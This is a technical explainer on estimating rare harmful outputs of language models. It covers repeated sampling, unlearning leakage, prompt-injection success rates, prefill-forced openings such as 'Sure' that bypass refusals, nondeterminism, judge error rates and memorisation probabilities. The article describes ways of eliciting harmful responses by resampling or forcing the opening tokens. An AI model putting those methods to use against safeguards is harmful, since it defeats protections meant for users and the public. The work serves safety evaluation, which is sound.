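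They also drew 1,024 responses to a single question about a fictitious author. Pairs of unlearning methods with identical greedy scores had very different spreads of sampled scores. For two methods, the greedy score matched the average sampled score but did not reflect the responses that leaked most.

Testing only the greedy response understated toxicity on harmful requests. For three small chat models, the average toxicity of 1,024 sampled responses to an example request was well above that of the greedy response.

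Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, applied an any-failure measure to unlearning. They drew 200 responses per question and worked out the chance of a leak for every smaller number of attempts. If $c$ of $n$ responses leak, the estimate for $k$ attempts is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ responses that contain at least one leak. With 2 leaks in 200 responses, the estimate for 50 attempts is 43.8%. Putting the observed rate of 1% into $1-(1-p)^{50}$ gives 39.5%, and that shortcut is too low on average. The formula works only up to $k=n$, so 200 responses cannot show what happens after 10,000.

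On questions about fictitious authors, a Llama model treated with NPO, a common unlearning method, leaked the answer 20.6% of the time in one attempt and 74.5% of the time within 128 attempts. A model that had never trained on the information went from 16.9% to 62.2%, so most of the apparent leakage was lucky guessing or answers close enough for the judge to accept. A repeated-sampling test of unlearning needs such a baseline, because any model that keeps guessing will sometimes be right.

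The ranking of the methods mostly stayed the same as $k$ grew, with exceptions. For example, the method LoUK leaked less often than BLUR-NPO on the first attempt (4.9% against 10.9%) but more often within 128 attempts (60.2% against 55.2%).

### New prompts or more responses?

Never repeating a prompt is the best policy only when finding new prompts takes no resources, which is rarely true in safety testing. Testers often use automated search to find prompts that a model handles badly, and each search step uses computing time that could have generated more responses.

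Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured this trade-off on 100 harmful requests and four open-weight models. One search step took as much computation as generating 35 to 392 responses of 256 tokens, depending on the search method. Most existing tests still used nearly all their computation on the search and generated only one greedy response at the end.

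Searching less and drawing 100 to 200 responses from the final prompt matched the harm found by those tests with the least computation, reducing it by a factor of up to 100. With computation held equal, adding repeated samples raised the share of requests with a failure by up to 37 percentage points. If a search step takes as much computation as 100 responses, following it with 100 responses instead of one only about doubles the total computation but gives 100 times as many chances to see a failure.

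Repeated sampling also reversed a safety ranking. With one response per request, Gemma 3 1B failed on 20% of the requests and Llama 3.1 8B on 37%. With 50 responses, Gemma failed on 87% and Llama on 79%. These rates come from prompts that a search had selected for difficulty, so they are weak evidence of how often either model fails in ordinary use.

A tester with a fixed set of prompts must decide which ones to resample. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a simple predictor on the results of the first five responses and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that failed in the longer test, while a random tenth would contain 10%. Picking the prompts most similar in meaning to known failures did almost as well, at 24%. Either method finds failures faster, but the selected prompts are not a random sample, so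 their failure rate overstates the rate for the whole set.

### Repeated attempts on frontier models

The models in these experiments are small. The largest of the five in the 10,000-sample test, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters. None of the five was tested with extended reasoning or in a longer conversation, either, so their exact percentages may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

For those models, 2026 figures come from a related test, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. VentureBeat reports results from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.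 In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost always succeed. The lower figure suggests that some attacks work often and others hardly ever. The same pattern appears in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time in one attempt and 20.0% within 15, compared with about 38% if the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed. For Claude Opus 5, the rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%. Because an attacker designs these inputs, the figures do not show how often the models would comply with a plain harmful request repeated thousands of times.

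Tests that do use ordinary prompts may draw very few responses. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, ran each prompt three times on seven frontier models and found average failure rates from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. Three runs are enough to separate models that far apart. To find the prompts that every model failed, the researchers counted a model as failing a prompt only if it failed at least two of the three runs. This rule catches consistent failures but tends to miss occasional ones. A prompt with a 10% failure probability has only a 2.8% chance of being counted as a failure, yet someone who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one bad response.

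## Why can the tester not choose which continuation appears?

A model's possible responses to a prompt form a tree. Each possible first token starts a branch, every branch splits again at the second token, and a complete response is one path through the tree. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible two-token openings. The decoding rule determines which path is taken, and the tester cannot influence it after sending the prompt.

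Because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, the first few tokens often determine whether the model refuses. The model usually declines after opening with "Sorry" and helps after opening with "Sure". The table shows a hypothetical case in which the response to a harmful request has only four possible openings.

| First token | Probability | Failure rate after this opening | Share of all responses that open this way and fail |
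|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (as in "I can't") | 0.960 | 0% | 0 |
| "Sorry" | 0.035 | 0% | 0 |
| "Here" | 0.004 | 10% | 0.0004 |
| "Sure" | 0.001 | 80% | 0.0008 |

The failure probability of this request is 0.0012. In a test of 1,000 responses, about 995 will open with "I" or "Sorry" and refuse in much the same words, so the tester learns little from most of them. On average, one response will open with "Sure", but 37% of such tests will have none. The tester would have to draw 100,000 responses on average to get 100 that open with "Sure".

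The tester can't simply discard the near-duplicates, because the share of failures is a correct estimate only if they are counted. Counting only distinct responses would usually overstate the rate of rare responses.

Asking the model for variety doesn't solve the problem either. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, compared drawing many samples by repeating a fixed prompt with letting the model write one sample after another in the same text. The second method generally matched the target distribution less well, and its samples tended to become alike. When the small model Alpaca-7B wrote sentences from a simple grammar this way after seeing one example, they all had the form noun, verb, noun. Newer models may do better, but each item in such a list still depends on the items before it, so the items are not independent responses to the original prompt.

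### Cutoffs remove branches

Some decoding rules prevent part of the tree from being sampled. In the example, "I" and "Sorry" have a combined probability of 0.995, so top-p sampling with a cutoff of 0.99 keeps those two and discards the others. The failure probability falls to zero, so no number of samples would show a failure. Top-k sampling with $k=3$ keeps "Here" but discards "Sure", which leaves a failure probability of 0.0004.

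As with greedy decoding, a clean test under either cutoff is weak evidence about a product that uses plain sampling. Testing with plain sampling when the product uses a cutoff is less serious, because plain sampling can produce every response that the product can. A given response may still be more or less common in the product than in the test. For example, if a top-k cutoff leaves only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the second token's probability rises to 0.4.

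Cutoffs apply at every step, so their effect grows with length. If a cutoff discarded 1% of the probability at each token, only 37% of 100-token samples drawn without the cutoff would consist entirely of permitted tokens, and less than 1% of 500-token samples would. Most of the discarded tokens are harmless, but a tester who uses the cutoff cannot see what would have followed them. Kuchnik and colleagues therefore treat the model and its decoding rule together as defining the set of strings that can appear.

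Some commercial services fix the sampling rule. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any top-p value other than the default of 0.99 and any temperature below 1. A tester can't try other settings on these models, but other API customers can't use them either, so the settings used in testing are less likely to differ from those used in deployment.

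### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

The continuation can change from run to run even under greedy decoding, which should always give the same one. In an experiment reported in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the open-weight model Qwen3-235B answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

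The differences come from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so the model's scores shift slightly with traffic. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the response then builds on a different text.

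Yuan, Li and colleagues recorded one such swap in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025). In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with about 1 point on the larger MATH500 set. The variation on AIME'24 disappeared when they used 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit.

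Sources differ on why the order of additions varies. Yuan and colleagues point to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab found that the chip gives identical results when it repeats a calculation with the same batch, and attributes the variation to changing batch sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise treats the thread explanation as incomplete. Yuan and colleagues' results fit either explanation, since they varied batch size among other things.

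Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 responses were identical. The change slowed the server, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate speed test. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from this and similar work that the lack of exact repeatability is an engineering problem with workable solutions, not a fundamental limit.

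A fixed seed has the same weakness as temperature zero. The seed fixes the random numbers used to pick tokens, but the same random number can pick a different token if the probabilities have changed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that small shifts can also change which tokens remain after a top-k cutoff. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that responses to thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's API still diverged, though only at a small number of token positions. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference now marks the seed setting as deprecated and states that "Determinism is not guaranteed".

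A tester may therefore be unable to reproduce a failure even with identical settings, and should save the full response when one occurs. The variation at temperature zero also cannot replace sampling. Rounding can swap two tokens only if they are nearly tied, so plain sampling would have chosen "Queens" and "New" about equally often at that point. The split of 992 to 8 reflects the state of the server more than the model's probabilities.

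### Forcing the opening

Repeatable output would let a tester replay a continuation but not choose a new one. To choose a new one, the tester has to write the first token or tokens of the response and let the model continue. Developers call this opening a prefill. In an example from Anthropic's *Create a Message* reference, the developer asks a multiple-choice question and starts the reply with "The best answer is (", so the model continues with a letter.

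In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) used forced openings to map the first level of the tree. They tested three open-weight models (Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B) on 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. For each request, they recorded the 100 most likely first tokens, forced each one, and drew 100 continuations of up to 384 tokens at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95. A copy of Qwen 3.8 27B judged the results and counted any attempt to comply as a failure, even if it was vague or wrong.

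They then looked at the requests that seemed safe, meaning the most likely opening led to no failures in 100 continuations. They counted an opening as high-risk if at least half of its continuations failed.

| | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with no failure after the likeliest opening | 64 | 94 | 87 |
| Of those, requests with a high-risk alternative opening | 34 (53.1%) | 64 (68.1%) | 30 (34.5%) |

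Gemma 4 is the safest of the three models when judged only by the most likely opening, with failures on six requests. But it also has the most requests with a high-risk alternative opening. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain much of this, because an opening with a true failure rate of 30% would reach 50 failures in 100 continuations less than once in 10,000 tries. Errors by the judge are a bigger concern, because one model graded everything using a broad definition of failure. The "safe" openings may also fail occasionally, since 100 clean continuations are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

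These figures are conditional risks: they show how often the model fails once it has taken a given opening. The failure probability of the whole request is a weighted sum,

$$p(x) = \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x)\, h_x(v)$$

where $\pi(v \mid x)$ is the probability that the response opens with token $v$ under the decoding rule in use, and $h_x(v)$ is the failure rate after that opening. In the hypothetical request, "Sure" has a probability of 0.001 and a failure rate of 80%, so it adds only 0.0008 to the failure probability. If every other opening were clean, a tester who reported 80% as the failure rate would be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

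Zhou and Wang's results for Gemma 4 show how much the weights matter. The average failure rate on the plain requests was 14.2% when all 100 openings counted equally, but 3.5% when each was weighted by how often the model produces it. The weighted rate was almost the same as the rate for the most likely opening alone. The high-risk alternatives were common in the tree, but the model almost never produced them under that decoding rule. A top-p cutoff does not apply to text that the tester writes, so some of these openings may even have had a weight of zero, and forcing can put a model on a branch that the deployed product would never enter.

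If the tester knows the weight, forcing requires far fewer samples. With 100 forced continuations of "Sure", the standard error of the 80% figure is 4 percentage points, or 5% of its value. Multiplying 80% by a known opening probability of 0.001 gives a failure probability of 0.0008 with the same relative error. Naive sampling would need about 500,000 responses to measure it that precisely.

A tester who cannot see the model's probabilities can estimate the weight by sampling. Measuring the probability of an opening that occurs once in 1,000 samples to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 draws, but each draw can stop after the first token.

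Longer openings give the tester more control but have smaller weights. Five tokens that each have a probability of 0.1 make an opening with a probability of 0.00001. The tester has to calculate the weight from the exact tokens they forced, because the same words can sometimes be split into tokens in several ways.

### What does a rarely taken branch tell a tester?

The weighted figure describes what users will see from a chatbot that accepts only prompts. The conditional figure also matters when anyone can download the model, because users who run it themselves can write the opening as easily as the tester did. Doing so would raise their chance of a harmful response to the hypothetical request from 0.12% to 80%.

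High-risk branches can also help show how the model's refusals work. Zhou and Wang cite earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects the start of a response. A model that has learned only to begin with a refusal has little protection once a response begins some other way. A model that returns to refusing after "Sure" is more robust, but a tester can't tell these two kinds of model apart if no sampled response reaches "Sure".

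Zhou and Wang's data suggest that the high-risk branches of a plain request mostly don't predict how jailbreaks will succeed. The researchers rewrote each request with nine known jailbreaks and picked out the cases in which the most likely opening token after the rewritten prompt was high-risk. The same token was also high-risk for the plain request in 78 of 416 cases for Gemma 3 (18.8%), 28 of 209 for Gemma 4 (13.4%) and 7 of 67 for Qwen 3.8 (10.4%). For Gemma 4, in about three-quarters of the cases the token was not among the plain request's 100 most likely openings. The risk of an opening depends on the prompt before it, so the risks measured for one wording are a poor guide to those for another.

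The map may be more useful for judging whether a model has safe alternatives. Zhou and Wang simulated a decoding rule that lowers the score of each opening in proportion to its measured risk. Across the rewritten prompts, the average weighted failure rate fell from 46.8% to 23.4% on Gemma 3, from 23.4% to 11.9% on Gemma 4 and from 7.9% to 1.0% on Qwen 3.8. Qwen had the most low-risk openings available. Zhou and Wang present the method as a diagnostic rather than a practical defence because it needs 1,600 trial responses per prompt.

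The full map needs up to 10,000 responses per request, or a million per model for the 100 plain requests. The large repeated-sampling experiment described earlier used as many per request, but the map distributes them differently across openings. In the hypothetical request, about ten of 10,000 naive samples would open with "Sure", while the map includes 100 that do. The map also includes 100 responses for each of many openings that may be too rare to affect the total.

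A tester could do much of this with fewer responses. An opening that fails at least half the time has less than a 0.1% chance of producing ten clean continuations in a row, so 1,000 responses are enough to screen 100 openings, and the tester can then resample the suspicious ones. The tester can also skip very improbable openings if the aim is to estimate $p(x)$, because they cannot add more than their combined probability. But trying 100 options for the second token as well would bring the total to a million responses per request, so an exhaustive search of the tree needs a different method.

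### Which commercial APIs allow it?

Zhou and Wang's method requires the tester to see the probabilities of the first token and to make the model start with a chosen token. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do both, but the leading commercial APIs offer less of this access than they used to.

Anthropic's older Claude models let the tester write the start of a response, called a prefill, but its newest models do not. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that a request with a prefill returns an error. The company's API reference lists no option for token probabilities, and its compatibility layer for OpenAI's software ignores requests for them. Price is a lesser obstacle. At Fable 5.2's rate of $40 per million output tokens, 10,000 responses of 384 tokens to one request would cost about $154, before any charge for reasoning.

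OpenAI's reference lists an option that returns the probabilities of up to 20 alternatives at each position, but support differs between models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" from the GPT-5 series. According to the same thread, GPT-5.1 still returned some log probabilities. The reference lists no setting that forces a response to begin with chosen text. It lists one that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens, strongly enough to ban them, though support for this may also vary by model. Banning "Sorry" would keep it from opening the response, but would also remove it from the rest of the text and so change the continuation being tested.

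*Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced token probabilities for the Gemini API in July 2025. Developers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working on the Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro previews, and one reply said it had disappeared from 2.5 as well. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the developer J_Kvt found that 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. These are users' reports, and the situation may have changed since.

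Reasoning adds another difficulty. Claude Fable 5.2 always has its thinking mode on, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning levels from low to max, with no setting that turns reasoning off. Such a model may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before the first word of its answer, and the probability that the answer opens with "Sure" depends on that reasoning. A single figure such as 0.001 would therefore be an average over many chains of reasoning.

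Anthropic recommends replacing prefills with instructions in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. This works for many applications, such as getting answers in a fixed format, but it doesn't give a tester the same measurement. An instruction to begin with "Sure" changes the prompt, so the tester can't multiply the failure rate under the new prompt by the probability of that opening to recover the rate under the original prompt. An outside tester who wants the original rate from these models has to use naive sampling or ask the models' developer for deeper access.

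## How do grading errors limit what a test can detect?

The sample sizes worked out earlier assume a judge who makes no mistakes. That is unrealistic for free responses, since a model can refuse or comply in many ways. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, and instead told parents to keep detergent away from their children. A program that looks for stock refusal phrases at the start of a response found none, so it counted the response as a failure.

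A judge can miss real failures and can raise false alarms. Let $s$ be the detection rate, the share of real failures that the judge flags, and let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of clean responses that it flags. If a share $p$ of all responses are failures, the share that the judge flags is

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

As failures get rarer, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second hardly changes. The table shows the effect for a good judge, with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.001$.

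| True failure rate | Flags per million responses | Share of flags that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,900 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,899 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,090 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| Never | 1,000 | 0% |

If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a million responses contain 100 failures. The judge flags 90 of them, along with about 1,000 clean responses. The observed rate $q$ cannot fall much below the judge's false positive rate $f$, however safe the model is. Drawing more samples makes $q$ more precise, but at failure rates this low, $q$ mostly measures the judge's false positives.

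### Prompts with at least one flag

False alarms are a bigger problem when a test counts the prompts with at least one flagged response, because each extra response is another chance for a false alarm. If a model never fails and the judge wrongly flags each response with probability $f$, the chance of at least one flag in $k$ responses is $1-(1-f)^k$. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 responses per prompt, the judge would flag about 63% of the prompts.

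In the 10,000-sample experiment, the judge flagged at least one response from Llama-3.1-8B on 74% of requests. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 7,400, spread evenly over the requests, would produce that figure even if there were no real failures. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its false-alarm rate on Olmo's responses was at most about 1 in 50,000, again if spread evenly. If the rate was equally low for Llama, most of the 74% is real, but the rate may have been higher because the two models write differently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* lists judge error as a limitation and prints examples of flagged responses, but reports no human check of them.

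Another group did check the same StrongREJECT judge. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that this judge had scored above 0.5, which on a five-step scale is the same cutoff as 0.75 or more. The responses came from four open-weight models and five ways of eliciting harmful answers, including plain repeated requests and "Best-of-N", which tries up to 10,000 slightly garbled versions of each request. The labellers counted 1,437 responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so only about 22% of the flags were real. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but it also states that the least harmful scores were the most common.)

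If each flag independently had a 22% chance of being real, ten flags on one request would give a 91% chance of at least one real failure. Flags on the same request are probably not independent, because a judge that misgrades one response will tend to misgrade similar ones. The paper still recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. It also multiplies each attack's success rate by the share of flags that are real, which in one comparison moves Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. This correction treats every flagged request as if it had one flag, so it underestimates success on requests with many.

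The 22% comes largely from attacks that distort the model's output, and it may be too low for plain requests. The rough manual check by Nguyen and colleagues still found failures on many plain requests. So repeated sampling does uncover real failures, but an any-failure rate based only on automated flags could be far from the true rate.

### Rules, trained classifiers and model judges

An exact rule works best when the failure is itself a string, such as a particular person's email address. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) present *BEAVER*, a system that computes bounds on a model's output probabilities and accepts any deterministic check, from string matching to a language model. They note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen check. If a deterministic judge misgrades a response, it will make the same mistake every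 time, so grading the response again doesn't help.

Davis and colleagues compared several judges on 1,361 responses to jailbreak attempts, of which people had labelled 291 (21.4%) as failures. The rates below follow from their counts.

| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Failure rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase rule | 95.5% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Yes/no question to Qwen 3.5 9B | 3.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
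| Yes/no question to Gemma 4 12B | 56.1% | 9.8% | 19.7% |
| Scoring rubric, Gemma 4 12B | 23.5% | 2.7% | 7.1% |
| Reconstruction, Gemma 4 12B | 70.3% | 8.9% | 22.0% |

In the last method, which is their own, a model sees only the response and guesses what request it answers. A fresh query to the model then compares the guess with decoys to see whether it matches the original request.

The yes/no question to Gemma gives almost the right failure rate, even though the judge misses 44% of the failures and 39% of its flags are wrong, because the two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true failure rate at which they cancel exactly, which in the notation used here is $p = f/(f+1-s)$. A judge overstates failure rates below this point and understates those above it. For the judge in the first table,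 with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.001$, the crossover is at about 1%, so that judge would overstate the rate of any rarer failure.

All the false-alarm rates in this comparison are far too high for detecting a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses. However, jailbreak responses are unusually confusing, and the judges were small models. Plain refusals should be easier to grade. The reconstruction method made no errors on a separate set of 34 generic refusals, but a set that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 8%.

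Davis and colleagues left out trained classifiers because those had learned from the same labelled data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four of them on 2,746 of its responses, half harmful and half harmless, and found that they did little better than chance. But these were difficult cases, because the StrongREJECT judge had already wrongly marked every harmless response in the set as harmful. The result shows that a second classifier is poor at filtering out the first one's false alarms. Taking a vote doesn't solve this, since the classifiers were almost unanimously wrong on some requests. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, the classifier Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT model used as judge raised far fewer false alarms but agreed less with people overall.

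### Error rates change with the responses

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them is risky, as *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) shows. In its study of agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks, a person checked the verdicts of one judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, on 855 pairs of responses, each with one response written with memory and one without.

| | Without memory | With memory |
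|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 4.5% | 16.5% |
| Detection rate | 95% | 99% |
| Unsafe responses according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Unsafe responses according to the person | 9.7% | 20.7% |

Memory raised the unsafe share by 20 percentage points based on the judge's labels, but by 11 based on the person's. Nearly half of the apparent effect came from a change in the judge's error rate.

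Some styles of response are more likely than others to cause false alarms. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of audio-language models, people labelled 500 responses and found 43 false alarms and 3 misses. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then gave related but harmless material, such as advice on prevention. A tester who estimated $f$ from one-line refusals would not see this kind of error.

Published error rates also have to be interpreted carefully because their denominators differ. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, both as shares of all 270 responses that two experts checked. The formula for $q$ uses the share of clean responses that the judge flagged and the share of failures that it missed. Calculated from the paper's other figures, each of these is about 13%.

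### Correcting the observed rate

If the tester knows $s$ and $f$, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat q - f}{s - f}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. In the running example, $\hat q = 0.00109$ and the formula correctly returns 0.0001.

In practice the tester has to estimate the false-alarm rate $f$ by having people label responses and counting how many clean ones the judge flags. Suppose they label 1,000 clean responses and the true rate is 0.001. The judge has a 37% chance of flagging none of them, which makes the corrected failure rate 12 times too high. It has a 37% chance of flagging one, which gives the correct failure rate, and a 26% chance of flagging two or more, which gives a negative failure rate.

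Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate. In this notation, with $n$ test responses and with $m_0$ clean responses and $m_1$ failures labelled by people, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2}$$

Sampling more test responses reduces only the first term. Even with unlimited test responses, reducing the standard error to half of $p$ in the example would take almost 500,000 labelled clean responses. Estimating the detection rate takes far fewer labels, since 100 labelled failures would contribute a standard error of only about 3% of $p$. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reach a similar conclusion for a related estimator. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a small error in the assumed $f$ biases their result about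 10,000 times as much as an equal error in $s$.

Real calibration sets are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that compared points from different peer reviews. It estimated the false-alarm rate from 94 negative examples, of which the judge got 91 right. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%, which may be tolerable for a common property but is too wide to detect a rare failure.

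*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, $s - f$, is small. For the yes/no question to Qwen in the comparison by Davis and colleagues, $s - f$ is only 2.8 percentage points, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by about 36.

Better statistical methods can help a little. Shen and colleagues restrict $s$ and $f$ to plausible ranges while estimating all three rates together, which lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. Those gains are useful when failures are common, but they don't make up for a shortage of hundreds of thousands of labels.

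A tester may only want to show that the failure rate is below some limit $\alpha$. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert this into a limit on the flag rate, $f + (s-f)\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.0001$ and the same judge, the tester must distinguish a flag rate of 0.00109 from the 0.001 expected for a model that never fails. By the standard formula, the tester needs about 800,000 responses for an 80% chance of doing so, even if $f$ is known exactly. With a perfect judge, 30,000 responses with no failures would be enough.

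Feng and colleagues also work out when using the judge's verdicts improves on a test that uses only the human labels. When failures are rare and their rate is close to the limit, the condition is roughly $f < s(2s-1)p$, where $f$ is the judge's false-alarm rate, $s$ is the share of failures it detects, and $p$ is the failure rate. A judge that detects 90% of failures therefore helps their test only if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.7 times the failure rate.

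### Human review of flagged responses

Having people read the flagged responses is usually more practical. In the running example, they would read 1,090 out of a million responses and confirm the 90 real failures. The confirmed rate is $sp$, which no longer depends on the judge's false alarms. In the 10,000-sample experiment, roughly 880 combinations of model and request had flagged responses, and reviewers could start by reading one from each.

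Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 5% of the 1,000 false alarms, they would add 50 spurious failures to the 90 real ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers rechecked 90 labels from hired annotators and agreed with 95% of them, so a 5% error rate is plausible.

Reading the flagged responses also cannot recover the ten failures that the judge missed. They are scattered among about 999,000 unflagged responses, and a random sample of 1,000 of those has only a 1% chance of containing one. The tester has to estimate $s$ from failures collected some other way, and those failures may be easier to spot than the ones the judge missed.

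A judge can miss nearly every case of the behaviour being tested and still agree with a reference judge on most responses. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight language models sorted the same 900 responses from Gemma 3 12B into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 128 cases of compliance. Llama-3.1-8B found none, and labelled most of those 128 responses as evasions. It still agreed with the reference on 78% of all responses, because most were refusals. Agreement is even less informative when failures are rare. If 1 in 10,000 responses is a failure, a judge that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

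Bin Safi suggests printing how often each judge uses each label. This takes no extra effort and would have exposed the problem here, but it would not catch a milder undercount of compliance, such as the reference judge's. On a sample of 89 of these responses, weighted to represent the full set, people put compliance at 28.2% and the reference judge at 14.9%.

Missed failures also weaken the rule of three. If a judge catches a share $s$ of failures, raises no false alarms, and flags none of $n$ responses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/(sn)$ instead of $3/n$. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge for customer-transaction agents that caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If it also caught a fifth of individual failures, 1,000 responses without a flag would give a bound of 1.5% instead of 0.3%. A tester who has no human labels from which to estimate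 $s$ can't derive an upper bound from a report of zero failures.

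## Can the tester specify a set of outputs and measure it directly?

If the failure is one exact string, such as a person's phone number, the tester can compute its probability directly, without samples or a fallible judge. The tester feeds the model the prompt followed by the string, and in a single pass the model gives a probability for every possible token at every position. Multiplying the probabilities of the string's tokens gives the chance that the model would write the string after that prompt. Researchers call this teacher forcing because the tester supplies the text instead of letting the model generate it.

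Teacher forcing calculates a passage's probability in one pass, however small that probability is. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.8, the passage has a probability of about 1.4 in 100,000. A tester who relied on sampling would need about 210,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once, and about 7 million to measure its probability to within 10%.

An output's probability still depends on the decoding rule, so the tester has to apply the temperature and any cutoff at each position before multiplying the token probabilities. Under top-k sampling, an output has probability zero if any of its tokens falls outside the top $k$ at its position.

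### Measuring memorised text

Researchers who study memorisation often use this method because they know exactly which text they are looking for. The traditional test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the other 50. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) replaced this yes-or-no result with the probability $p$ of the second 50 tokens. They then calculated the chance of the passage appearing within $n$ attempts as $1-(1-p)^n$. To check the calculation, they drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the results matched.

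One of their examples shows how greedy decoding can miss a memorised passage. Pythia 12B, an open-weight model, ranked the correct token first for the first 36 tokens. The correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding diverged from the passage there. Every later token of the true passage would have ranked first. Under top-k sampling with $k = 40$, the model writes the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

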